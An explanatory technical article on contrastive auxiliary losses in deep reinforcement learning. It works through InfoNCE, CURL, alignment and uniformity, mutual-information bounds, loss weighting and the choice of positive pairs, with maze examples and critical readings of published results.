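# Contrastive auxiliary losses in reinforcement learning and the features agents learn

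## What is a policy network's representation, and why add a second loss to it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At every time step the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward. It learns from these rewards alone, without being told which action was right. When the observations are images, a neural network called the policy network usually chooses the actions. Its early layers turn each image into a much shorter list of numbers, the representation, on which every later layer depends. Reward can train those early layers by itself, but often slowly and narrowly, so researchers often add a second training objective, such as a contrastive loss. People claim that the representations a contrastive loss produces are more compact, carry over to new tasks,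 and are easier to inspect.

### Learning from reward in a small maze

A maze from *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the vocabulary. The maze is an image of 15 by 15 pixels, with one pixel per cell and three colour values per pixel, for a total of 675 numbers. The image shows where the agent is but not where the goal is. At each step the agent tries to move one cell up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step earns 0.

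The policy is the agent's rule for choosing: given an observation, it assigns a probability to each action. Training aims to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1; Wang and colleagues set it to 0.99. An agent that reaches the goal on its 20th move gets a return of $0.99^{19}$, about 0.83. If it takes 50 moves, the return is about 0.61. Shorter routes therefore have higher returns, although every successful episode gives the same reward of 1.

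The value function gives the expected return from a state under the current policy. For a good policy in the maze, it rises steadily along the path to the goal. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). After a move, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate for the old cell with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new cell. Training makes the move more likely in that situation if the result was better than the estimate, and less likely if it was worse. The agents in the maze study had no separate actor. One network estimated the return of each of the four moves, and the agent mostly took the move with the highest estimate.

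### Encoder, heads and features

Both kinds of agent have a two-part network. The encoder $\phi$ maps an observation $o$ to a vector $z = \phi(o)$, which is the representation. Small networks called heads map $z$ to the outputs the algorithm uses, such as action probabilities or a value. In the standard version of the maze agents, the encoder had two convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and one linear layer, and it reduced the 675 input numbers to 32. A head with two hidden layers of 64 units turned those 32 numbers into estimates for the four moves. In an actor-critic agent, the actor and the critic often share one encoder, though some designs give each its own.

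A feature, in the narrow sense that Wang and colleagues use, is one entry of $z$. It is often more useful to also count directions, which are weighted sums of entries. For example, 0.6 times the third entry minus 0.8 times the eleventh might grow steadily as the agent moves from the left edge of the maze to the right, even if neither entry does so alone. The first layer of a head computes weighted sums anyway, so it can use a direction as readily as a single entry. Rotating the whole space of vectors and undoing the rotation in the head's first layer would change every entry of $z$, but the agent would act exactly as before. There is therefore no strong reason to expect a single entry to encode a quantity such as the agent's column.

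### What reward alone does to an encoder

When an agent has no other objective, its encoder changes only through errors passed back from the heads, and those errors all derive from reward. The basic weakness, according to Botteghi, Poel and Brune (2022) in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is that a reward evaluates the agent's decision without indicating which decision would have been best.

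In the maze there is at first hardly any grading at all. Suppose the untrained agent wanders about and never finds the goal. Every reward is 0, so the return from every cell is 0. A critic that outputs 0 for every image is then exactly right, and the correction to the actor, which depends on the gap between outcome and estimate, vanishes too. The encoder could map all images to one and the same vector and neither loss would suffer. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, make the same point about sparse rewards in general: it can take very long to train features that recognise the situations just before a reward. (Wang and colleagues softened the problem by starting each episode in a random cell, so that some episodes begin next to the goal.)

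Now suppose the agent reaches the goal by chance after 60 moves. It has one reward with which to judge 60 decisions, some of them detours. A learned critic can turn a reward of +1 upon success into a dense signal, according to an introduction to actor-critic methods on InformIT, a technical publisher's site. In the maze, the critic's estimate rises first next to the goal, then one cell further out, and so on. But the critic learns from the same reward, and usually through the same encoder, so it can't provide this signal until the agent has succeeded at least once.

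Plentiful reward would solve both of these problems, but it would still be specific to one task. The definition of an optimal encoder in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. An encoder is optimal if some head on top of it reaches the lowest loss that any encoder and head could reach together, and no other encoder with that property has fewer distinct outputs. In the paper's example, an inspector on an assembly line can accept or reject each part. An optimal encoder for the actor has just two outputs, one for all the scenes that call for "accept" and one for the rest.

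In the maze, this definition leaves at most four distinct vectors, one per move. These are enough for the original goal. If the goal changes location, though, the encoder is close to useless, because any two cells from which the agent used to move left share a vector, and no new head can tell them apart.

Training need not reach that limit, but Garcin and colleagues found a similar tendency in trained agents. They used PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, and compared a shared encoder with separate ones. One measure was how well the vectors distinguish pairs of consecutive observations from unrelated pairs. The actor scored 96% lower with its own encoder than with a shared one, while the critic scored 324% higher. Features trained only on the actor's objective therefore lost most of their information about how one moment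 leads to the next, which would help an agent given a new goal in the same maze.

### The auxiliary loss

The remedy is to add a term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. Both losses depend on the encoder, so both affect how training updates its weights. The agent does not use the auxiliary part to choose actions, so the designer can discard it after training. The auxiliary loss requires no extra experience because it provides more training signal from the same stored observations. It also acts as a regulariser, which means it favours some solutions over others that fit the main objective equally well. In the maze, very many encoders support the same good policy, and the auxiliary loss helps determine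 which one training produces.

Researchers had tried side tasks of this kind since at least the early 1990s, mostly learning a model of the environment. UNREAL, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2016, made them prominent in deep reinforcement learning. It added more heads to the network of A3C, an actor-critic algorithm.

One of these heads learned a task called pixel control. The central part of the screen was divided into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. For each cell and each action, the head estimated how much the pixels there would change over the coming steps if the agent tried to change them as much as possible. The agent never followed these pixel-changing policies, which served only to force information about the effects of actions into the shared layers.

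Another head received three successive frames and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Rewards were rare, so the researchers drew half of this head's training examples from moments that led to one. Such a skewed sample would distort a value estimate, but it did no harm here because nothing else in the agent used the head's output, so the skew could affect only the features. A third addition gave the critic extra training on stored experience.

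On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, UNREAL raised the mean score of the best three training runs from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, a factor of 1.6. Only the median more than doubled, from 45% to 92%, although the paper describes the mean that way. Perhaps more important, UNREAL reached A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps.

A smaller experiment in the same paper replaced pixel control with other objectives on three maze-navigation levels and retuned each variant. Training the network to reconstruct its input image sped up early learning, but final performance was worse than plain A3C's. Predicting the immediate change in pixels did better, and learning to control the change did best. The researchers suspect that reconstruction made the network focus on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. A second loss can therefore make an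 agent worse. Pixel control can also bias the features. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that giving it too large a weight pulls them towards whatever changes pixel intensity most, which may be mere randomness. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) notes that an auxiliary task is not generally guaranteed to help the main one, and that $\lambda$ needs tuning.

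### Contrastive losses in words

A contrastive loss compares observations with each other, whereas reconstruction and pixel control both refer back to pixels. Each comparison involves one observation, called the anchor, a positive, whose vector should lie near the anchor's, and several negatives, whose vectors should lie far from it. Echchahed and Castro describe two usual sources of positives: a randomly altered copy of the anchor image, or an observation from a nearby time step. Negatives are typically other observations from the same batch of experience. Without negatives or some substitute, the network could minimize the loss by giving every image the same vector, which is the extreme form of collapse. The most common formula is InfoNCE. CURL, from 2020, is a well-known agent that uses a contrastive loss.

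In the maze, suppose the anchor is the image at some step, the positive is the image two steps later, and the negatives are images from random other moments. Two steps later the agent is at most two cells away, while a random image will usually show it farther away. The loss therefore pulls the vectors of neighbouring cells together and pushes the others apart. The result should resemble a map of the maze based on walking distance, with two cells on either side of a wall far apart if the way round is long. The loss doesn't depend on the goal, so an agent that had never found the goal could learn the same map, and the map would still be good after the goal had moved.

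That is the hope, but Echchahed and Castro point out that the loss is also limited by not using reward, the only signal that indicates what matters for the task.

### Three claims and what would refute them

The claims come largely from the broader literature on learned representations, where they often appear as aims. Echchahed and Castro describe reducing sensory input to compact representations, transferring driving policies more easily from two cities to two others, and using sparse features to make it easier to see what drives a decision. Botteghi and colleagues likewise hope that a few well-chosen state variables will give insight into black-box agents. Testing such claims for contrastive losses requires comparing two agents with the same architecture, amount of experience and image alterations, only one of which has the contrastive term.

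Since the designer sets the length of $z$ in advance, compactness has to mean how much of the available space the vectors fill. Effective rank measures this. If the 32-entry vectors from thousands of maze images all lay close to a flat plane, for example, their effective rank would be about two. The claim is that adding the contrastive loss lowers the effective rank without reducing the agent's return. If the rank falls but the policy gets worse, the representation has collapsed.

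People sometimes also use the word to mean that the encoder merges observations that do not need to be distinguished. The number of dimensions does not show how much an encoder has merged. A representation that consists of the agent's row and column has only two dimensions and merges nothing, whereas the four-vector encoder merges nearly everything and can still span three dimensions.

Wang and colleagues use a strict test of transfer. They train an agent on one goal, freeze its encoder, and train a new head on top to reach another goal. If the head learns faster than a new agent that trains its whole network from scratch, the features transfer. The encoder is frozen because any improvement might otherwise come from its further training. The maze allows 173 goal positions at varying distances from the original, so the test can also show how different a task can be before the features stop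 helping. To support a claim that a contrastive loss improves transfer, the contrastive encoder must do better than both an agent trained from scratch and a frozen encoder trained on reward alone.

Ease of inspection is the vaguest of the three. A workable definition is that a simple method, usually a linear probe, can recover a quantity we already know to look for, such as the agent's row and column, more accurately from $z$ when the agent was trained with the contrastive loss. This does not show that the policy acts on that quantity. The claim is false if the probe does equally well on an agent trained without the contrastive loss, and it means little if the probe does equally well on an untrained encoder with random weights.

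## How does a contrastive loss change the encoder?

When the auxiliary loss is contrastive, the joint objective becomes

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

Each training step changes the encoder's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum of the reinforcement learning loss and the contrastive loss. The contrastive term depends only on the vectors the encoder produces for a batch of observations, not on reward, so it changes the weights in ways that move those vectors relative to each other.

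### InfoNCE and a worked example

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE for a method that predicts later parts of a signal from earlier ones. Take an anchor with vector $q$ and $K$ candidates, of which one is the positive, $k_+$, and the other $K-1$ are negatives. A score $s(q,k)$ measures how well a candidate matches the anchor; the simplest choice is the dot product. The loss is

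$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,k_+)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(q,k_j)}}$$

averaged over many anchors. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right candidate, so the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier with $K$ options. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, print the formula without the minus sign. Minimising that version would push anchors away from their positives, but their code uses standard cross-entropy and has the right sign. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, restore the minus when they restate CURL's loss.

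Suppose the positive has a score of 2 and two negatives have scores of 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the loss is $-\log 0.665$, or 0.41. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would produce three equal scores and a loss of $\log 3$, or 1.10. With $K$ candidates, the loss for such an encoder is always $\log K$, the same as from assigning each candidate equal probability.

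The gradient on each score is the candidate's probability, minus 1 if the candidate is the positive. Here that gives −0.335 for the positive and +0.245 and +0.090 for the negatives. Training moves against the gradient, so the positive's score rises and both negatives' scores fall. The gradient on the negative that scored 1 is almost three times the gradient on the one that scored 0, so among the negatives, most of the correction goes to the images that the encoder scores as most similar to the anchor. The gradients sum to zero, so once the positive's probability reaches 0.99, those on the negatives total only 0.01, and this anchor has almost no further effect on the encoder.

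With dot-product scores, the corresponding change in the anchor's vector is

$$\Delta q \propto k_+ - \sum_{j} p_j k_j$$

A gradient step moves the anchor towards the positive and away from the average of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities $p_j$. For example, an anchor at (2, 0), a positive at (1, 0), and negatives at (0.5, 0.87) and (0, 1) give the scores above. A step of size 1 moves the anchor to (2.21, −0.30), which changes the scores to 2.21, 0.84 and −0.30 and lowers the loss to 0.29. If the gradient also passes through the candidates, the positive moves in the anchor's direction in proportion to $1 - p_j$, and each negative moves in the opposite direction in proportion to its $p_j$.

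The encoder uses the same weights for every image, so when the optimiser changes them to pull two images' vectors together, it also shifts the vectors of similar images. This can affect images that were never in the batch, and a correction for one anchor can undo part of the correction for another.

### Pulling together and spreading out

The logarithm of the fraction splits into two terms:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -s(q,k_+) + \log \sum_{j} e^{s(q,k_j)}$$

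In the example these are −2 and 2.41. The first term falls as the positive pair becomes more similar. The second falls as the anchor's scores with all the candidates go down, which pushes vectors apart. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, call the two resulting properties alignment and uniformity. They study the common case in which every vector $f(x)$ has length 1, so that all vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, and the score is the dot product divided by a constant $\tau$, the temperature. They prove that as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

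$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a positive pair and $x^-$ is a random other observation. The first term is lowest exactly when both members of every positive pair have the same vector. The second is lowest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly, provided that some encoder can achieve this. The difference from the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

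Wang and Isola also give each property a measure that researchers can compute for any encoder. Alignment is the average distance between positive pairs, raised to a power $\alpha$. Uniformity is

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

for randomly drawn $x$ and $y$ and a positive constant $t$. It is dominated by pairs that lie close together, so a few tight clumps make it noticeably worse. Lower is better for both.

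Wang and Isola trained encoders to map small photographs to points on a circle. After contrastive training, the points covered the circle more evenly (uniformity) than with random weights or after training on class labels, and altered copies of the same photograph were close together (alignment). In larger tests on images and text, optimising measures of these two properties directly, without a contrastive loss, gave features that did as well or better on later tasks. This is good evidence that alignment and uniformity account for most of what the loss achieves on a fixed dataset. The result may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning, because an agent's dataset changes as it learns and its encoder also has to serve the reinforcement-learning loss.

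The two properties can also conflict. The maze from the previous section has 225 cells, so its images can take at most 225 forms. If all altered copies of an image have the same vector, there are at most 225 points on the sphere, and no finite set of points covers it evenly. Training then ends in a compromise between the two properties. Even coverage also uses every available dimension, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that contrastive features are compact.

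The theorem depends on the vectors having a fixed length. Without that constraint, the network can lower the loss just by making its scores bigger. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 without changing which images lie in similar directions. CURL does not fix the length. It uses the score $q^{\top}Wk$ and learns the matrix $W$ along with the encoder. A final squashing function keeps each entry of the vectors between −1 and 1, but the entries of $W$, and so the scores, can still grow. Srinivas and colleagues report that this score worked better than the fixed-length version, but they show the comparison for only one task, a simulated running cheetah. The proof therefore does not strictly cover CURL's loss, though alignment and uniformity are still a useful guide to what it does.

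### The mutual-information bound

Researchers often explain InfoNCE in terms of mutual information instead. The mutual information $I(x;y)$ of two observations is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. van den Oord and colleagues show that

$$I(x;y) \ge \log K - L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

If the average loss with three candidates were 0.41, an anchor and its positive would share at least 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69 nats of information, or about one bit. Lowering the loss raises this guaranteed minimum.

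The same derivation shows that an ideal network would learn a score equal, apart from a constant, to the logarithm of how much more often a candidate occurs with this anchor than it occurs in general. Suppose the positive is the observation two steps after the anchor. If the agent spends 1% of its time in some cell of the maze but is there 20% of the time two steps after visiting a particular neighbouring cell, the ratio is 20 and the ideal score for that pair is about 3.0. The ideal score does not depend on the number of negatives.

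The number of candidates, $K$, limits the estimate of mutual information. The estimate is $\log K$ minus the loss, and the loss is never negative, so the estimate can't exceed $\log K$ however much information the two observations share. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) tested this on artificial data with known mutual information. When the batch was small and the true value was large, the estimate stopped rising as the true value increased, so the error grew. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that natural images are likely to exceed the limit. CURL compares each anchor with 512 candidates on robot-control tasks and 32 on Atari games, so the limits are 9 bits and 5 bits. Once the encoder can reliably find the right image among 32, the loss does very little to make it record more information.

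Nilaksh and colleagues tried a much smaller set in streaming reinforcement learning, where the agent discards each observation almost immediately. They gave a CURL agent a memory of only five observations, and it averaged −0.03 across 26 Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. They blame the small number of negatives. That seems plausible, but the same agent scored only 0.04 without CURL, so the contrastive loss had little performance to damage.

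A higher bound on mutual information doesn't guarantee better features. Wang and Isola cite a 2019 finding by Tschannen and colleagues that tighter bounds often lead to worse results on later tasks. Any reversible scrambling of the vectors leaves their mutual information unchanged, but it could make the agent's position in the maze impossible to read with a linear probe. So high mutual information alone is no reason to expect features that are easy to inspect.

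### CURL step by step

CURL adds the InfoNCE loss to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. For the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated physical tasks such as balancing a pole or making a figure walk, that algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). CURL calls the anchor the query and the candidates the keys.

1. The algorithm draws 512 observations from the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience. Each observation is a stack of three successive frames of 100 by 100 pixels.
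2. It cuts two random crops of 84 by 84 pixels from each observation. One is the query and the other is the key. All the frames in a stack get the same crop, so that the crop does not create false motion.
3. The encoder turns each query into a vector of 50 numbers.
4. A second network of the same design, the key encoder, does the same for each key. No gradient passes through it.
5. The algorithm computes $q^{\top}Wk$ for every query and every key, which gives a table of 512 by 512 scores. In each row, the key from the same observation is the positive and the other 511 are negatives.
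6. It computes the cross-entropy for each row, averages the results, and uses the gradient to update the encoder and $W$.
7. It sets each weight of the key encoder to 95% of its old value plus 5% of the matching weight in the main encoder.

Because of the last step, about half of any change in the main encoder reaches the key encoder after 14 updates. This makes the keys a steadier target than if one encoder produced both sets of vectors. In the worked example, each update directly moves only the anchor, and the positive and negatives follow gradually.

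The two crops of a positive pair differ only in position, by at most 15 pixels in each direction, so the loss trains the encoder to ignore small shifts of the whole image and keep whatever distinguishes one stored moment from another. Positives from later time steps, as in the maze example, would favour different features. A stack of frames shows speed, even though CURL does not predict the future. Srinivas and colleagues tested a version that encoded each frame separately and compared only single frames, and it did worse on most tasks. The exceptions were reaching for a target and catching a ball in a cup, for which they think a still image is informative enough.

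CURL's headline results are for very short training. After 100,000 simulator steps on six DeepMind Control tasks, its median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined experience. By the paper's scores, CURL's median was also about 1.6 times that of SAC with an added image-reconstruction loss, which had a higher median than Dreamer, and about 3 times that of SAC on raw pixels, the algorithm CURL builds on.

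On 26 Atari games, CURL's reported median score after 100,000 steps is 1.2 times that of SimPLe, an agent that learns a model. Each step is one decision, and 100,000 steps is roughly two hours of play. Efficient Rainbow is the more informative baseline because CURL extends that algorithm on Atari.

| Atari, 100,000 decisions | Median score, % of human | Mean score, % of human |
|---|---|---|
| CURL | 17.5 | 38.1 |
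| Efficient Rainbow | 16.1 | 28.5 |
| SimPLe | 14.4 | 44.3 |

CURL's median score is only 1.1 times Efficient Rainbow's, and SimPLe's mean score is higher than CURL's. According to the paper's text, CURL beat Efficient Rainbow on 19 of the 26 games, but the paper's score table shows 18. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the contrastive loss, because CURL also feeds cropped images to the underlying algorithm. Researchers dispute how much of the gain comes from the crops.

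### Which gradients reach the encoder

In the joint objective, $L_{\text{RL}}$ looks like a single quantity. In an actor-critic agent it has two parts, the actor's loss and the critic's, and they need not both train the encoder. Srinivas and colleagues state that CURL's encoder receives gradients from the contrastive loss and from the critic. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, who extended CURL's design to many other auxiliary losses, are explicit about the actor. Their actor update leaves the image encoder unchanged, "for stability concerns". For SAC agents of this type, the gradient on the encoder's weights $\phi$ is then

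$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{critic}} + \lambda \nabla_\phi L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

Strictly, the contrastive loss regularises the policy's input rather than the policy itself. The actor's head takes the encoder's vectors as given and learns from its own loss, which has no contrastive term. If two crops of the same image have nearly the same vector, a smooth head will output nearly the same action for both. But the objective does not force the head to be smooth, and a head with large weights could still turn a small difference between vectors into a large difference between actions.

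In the plain SAC agent, the critic also trains the encoder, so the encoder's features should not have the gaps that Garcin and colleagues found in features trained only on the actor's objective. A comparison with the plain agent therefore shows how the contrastive loss changes features that a critic already trains.

Rainbow has no separate actor, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimated value. The errors in those estimates help train the encoder, so the contrastive loss and the reinforcement-learning loss both train the network that chooses the actions. The contrastive loss still does not constrain that network's head.

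Srinivas and colleagues also stopped the critic's gradient before the encoder's convolutional layers, so that only the contrastive loss trained those layers. The agent still learned a nearly optimal policy on most of the tasks they tried. The main exception was the cheetah task, where performance fell substantially. Comparing crops was apparently enough to extract most of what the other tasks required, but on the cheetah task the critic's gradient supplied something that the contrastive loss did not.

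### In what sense it is a regulariser

Weight decay, the most familiar regulariser, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Its gradient pulls every weight towards zero by an amount that does not depend on the images the agent has seen. The contrastive loss does depend on the images and does not directly penalise large weights, so two encoders with equally large weights can have very different contrastive losses. The two regularisers can oppose each other, because larger weights in $W$ make the scores more extreme, which can lower the contrastive loss.

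Weight decay and the contrastive loss are both regularisers, but they select nearly opposite solutions in the maze before the first reward, when the critic's loss can't distinguish between encoders. Weight decay would favour an encoder with all its weights at zero, which gives every image the same vector, while the contrastive loss would favour one that gives different cells different vectors.

The contrastive loss can also do more than break ties. When the two objectives disagree, training tends to settle where their gradients cancel:

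$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{RL}} = -\lambda \nabla_\phi L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

At such a point, a small change to the encoder could still lower the critic's loss, but it would raise the contrastive term by the same amount. The distance between this point and the critic's own optimum depends on $\lambda$.

### Choosing the weight

If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the encoder is nearly the same as one trained on reward alone, and it also learns slowly at first when rewards are rare. If $\lambda$ is very large, the critic's gradient has little effect, and the agent approaches the version in which only the contrastive loss trains the convolutional layers. The heads can still learn, but from features that may omit information the task requires. The cheetah result suggests that this can reduce performance.

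Srinivas and colleagues say that CURL gives its contrastive and reinforcement learning losses equal weight, so the balance between them needs no tuning. The weights are equal for the DeepMind Control tasks and for 22 of the 26 Atari games, but the paper's appendix lists a weight of 0.05 for Pong, Freeway, Boxing and Private Eye.

$\lambda$ does not always appear as a number in the code. In the version by Li and colleagues, Rainbow minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, while SAC alternates between a step on its own loss and a step on the auxiliary loss. CURL uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If the auxiliary loss has its own Adam optimiser, multiplying that loss by 10 changes almost nothing, and the learning rate instead controls how strongly the loss affects the encoder.

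The choice of loss can matter more than its exact weight. Li and colleagues found that some auxiliary losses, such as guessing whether two frames were in the right order, made SAC perform worse than it did without auxiliary losses or image alterations. Nilaksh and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 for a loss called SPR and got mean Atari scores of 1.18, 1.09 and 1.13 times human level, a small difference given how much scores vary between games. SPR trains the encoder to predict its own future vectors and uses no negatives, so neither result is direct evidence about InfoNCE, though both concern the same kind of shared encoder.

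A single weight also can't fix a conflict of direction. Nilaksh and colleagues measured the angle between the update from the reinforcement-learning loss and the update from SPR. In one algorithm the two were almost at right angles, so neither interfered much with the other. In another, Stream Q(λ), which used a different optimiser for each loss, they often pointed in partly opposite directions, and adding SPR lowered the mean score from 0.48 to 0.28. The researchers then removed the part of the SPR update that lay along the reinforcement-learning update:

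$$\tilde{u}_{\text{aux}} = u_{\text{aux}} - \frac{u_{\text{aux}} \cdot u_{\text{RL}}}{\|u_{\text{RL}}\|^2}\, u_{\text{RL}}$$

For example, if the reinforcement-learning update is (1, 0) and the auxiliary update is (−0.5, 1), removing the part of the auxiliary update that opposes the reinforcement-learning update leaves (0, 1). Combining this correction with a similar one for the overlap between successive SPR updates raised the mean score to 0.61. The second correction had not helped on its own, so most of the recovery probably came from removing the conflict between the reinforcement-learning and auxiliary updates.

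## How does the choice of pairs decide what the features keep?

CURL uses two crops of the same image as a positive pair, but InfoNCE works with any rule for choosing positives and negatives. That rule largely determines what the encoder learns, because the encoder can discard whatever differs within positive pairs but must keep something that separates positives from negatives.

Both parts follow from the ideal score that van den Oord and colleagues derived. Apart from a constant, it is

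$$s^*(q,k) = \log \frac{p_{\text{pos}}(k \mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(k)}$$

The numerator is how often candidate $k$ occurs as a positive for anchor $q$, and the denominator is how often it occurs as a negative. A detail of $k$ that leaves this ratio unchanged can't help lower the loss. Suppose a lamp in one corner of the maze image switches on or off at random at every step. It is on in half of the positives and half of the negatives, whatever the anchor, so the encoder can ignore it. The agent's position, however, changes the ratio a lot if the positive is the image two steps later.

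The choice of pairs doesn't fully determine what the features keep. An encoder with spare capacity can still represent the lamp in a direction that hardly affects the scores. The encoder also needs only enough information to identify the positive, so if either of two cues would do, it can rely on one and never learn the other.

### Pairs close in time

An anchor and a positive from a later time step share only what has lasted between them. In the maze, if the gap is one or two steps, the encoder has to record the agent's position quite precisely. After 30 steps of wandering, the agent could be in any of dozens of cells, so recording its rough region works nearly as well.

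A very short gap is also a problem, because even short-lived details stay the same across it. Van den Oord and colleagues measured this on speech, using steps of 10 milliseconds and a linear probe that tried to identify the speech sound from the features. With predictions up to 2 steps ahead, the probe was right 28.5% of the time, hardly better than the 27.6% it reached on an encoder with random weights. Its accuracy rose to 57.6% with predictions up to 4 steps ahead and 64.6% with 12, then fell slightly to 63.8% with 16. Neighbouring slices of sound are so alike that the encoder can match them without recording which speech sound they belong to.

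van den Oord and colleagues call their method contrastive predictive coding. They also added it to A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D environments. A2C's encoder turned each frame into a vector, and a recurrent layer combined these vectors into a running summary of what the agent had seen. That summary was the anchor. The positives were the vectors of later frames, up to 30 steps ahead, with a separate score matrix for each gap. There was no replay buffer, so the predictions had to keep up with a policy that was changing all the time.

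After a billion frames, the agents with the contrastive loss did significantly better on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, a game of laser tag against three opponents, the loss neither helped nor hurt. The researchers suspect that this task needs no memory, since a player can react to what is on the screen. If so, part of the gain on the other four may come from better memory rather than better features. The loss trained the recurrent layer and the encoder together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

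Augmented Temporal Contrast, which Stooke and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses observations a short time apart as the anchor and the positive, and alters each at random. The encoder may therefore discard small shifts of the image and anything that changes within a few steps. The loss doesn't depend on reward or on the agent's current heads, so it can train an encoder before reinforcement learning begins, and researchers have used it to test transfer.

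Features learned from time pairs also depend on the policy that collected the data, since $p_{\text{pos}}(k \mid q)$ describes where the agent goes. If a trained agent always takes the same route through the maze, the loss provides very little training signal about the side corridors.

### Pairs with similar returns

Pairs chosen by time contain no information about reward. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses reward to choose pairs, selecting positives with about the same return as the anchor.

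This would be risky if applied to cells of the maze. Under a good policy, the return depends only on the number of moves left, so all cells 20 moves from the goal would get the same vector, even if the agent has to go left from one and right from another. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing observation-action combinations. "Left from here" and "up from there" can then share a vector if they lead to the same return, and the agent can still compare the four moves available in any cell.

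Their theory divides the range of possible returns into $K$ equal bins and merges two observation-action pairs only if both have the same probability of landing in each bin. They prove that estimates based on the merged pairs can match the true expected returns to within

$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{K}$$

In the maze, returns lie between 0 and 1, so 20 bins would limit the error to at most 0.05. That limit is too loose for choosing moves, because moving towards the goal rather than away from it leaves two fewer moves to make, which changes the return by only about 2%.

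The practical algorithm is cruder than the theory because an agent observes individual returns, not their probabilities. On Atari, Liu and colleagues split each trajectory into segments, starting a new one whenever the agent received a reward. The positive comes from the same segment as the anchor, and the negative is a random moment from the replay buffer. A small network then predicts whether two vectors form a positive pair, and the loss is its squared error instead of InfoNCE.

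In the maze, the only reward comes at the end, so a whole episode would be one segment. The first and last moves of a 60-move episode would count as a positive pair, although their discounted returns are 0.55 and 1. The rule would then pair any two moves from the same episode, which amounts to pairing by time with a very long gap. It would work more as intended in Atari games with frequent rewards, but even there a positive is always near the anchor in time.

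This limits what the paper's measurements on the game Alien can show. Liu and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between the anchor's vector and those of positives and negatives during training. By the time the agent played well, positives had vectors similar to the anchor's and negatives did not. The same pattern appeared later in plain Rainbow, so reinforcement learning alone moves the features in this direction, and the auxiliary loss speeds this up. But the measurement can't show whether the encoder groups moments by return or by time, and it uses the same kind of pairs that the loss trains on. Alien was also the only game they examined this way.

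The scores are modest evidence that the return-based loss helps. After 100,000 decisions on 26 Atari games, the median score was 18.5% of human level with the loss and 16.7% for the same network without it. In the paper's score table, the loss helped on 21 of the 26 games, often by a small margin. Adding CURL's loss as well raised the median to 19.6%, as one would expect if crops and returns preserve partly different information. Each figure is based on only five training runs per game.

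### Pairs with similar actions

Observations can also be paired by action. In *Learning Representations in Video Game Agents with Supervised Contrastive Imitation Learning*, Celemin, Brennan and colleagues (2025) train agents at Sony to copy recorded play. Because this is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, there is no reward, and the main loss measures how well the network predicts the demonstrator's action. The contrastive loss treats observations in the batch as positives if they share a recorded action and treats the rest as negatives.

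Joystick positions are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers divide each axis into bins and give every combination of bins and buttons its own label. With two axes of five bins each and one button, there would be 50 labels. An anchor with a rare label may have no positive in the batch, so they recommend large batches. They deliberately avoid altering the images, because shifting or mirroring a frame can change which action is right, for instance when the player has to jump at a precise distance from an obstacle. CURL crops frames on the opposite assumption, that shifting a frame doesn't change the right action.

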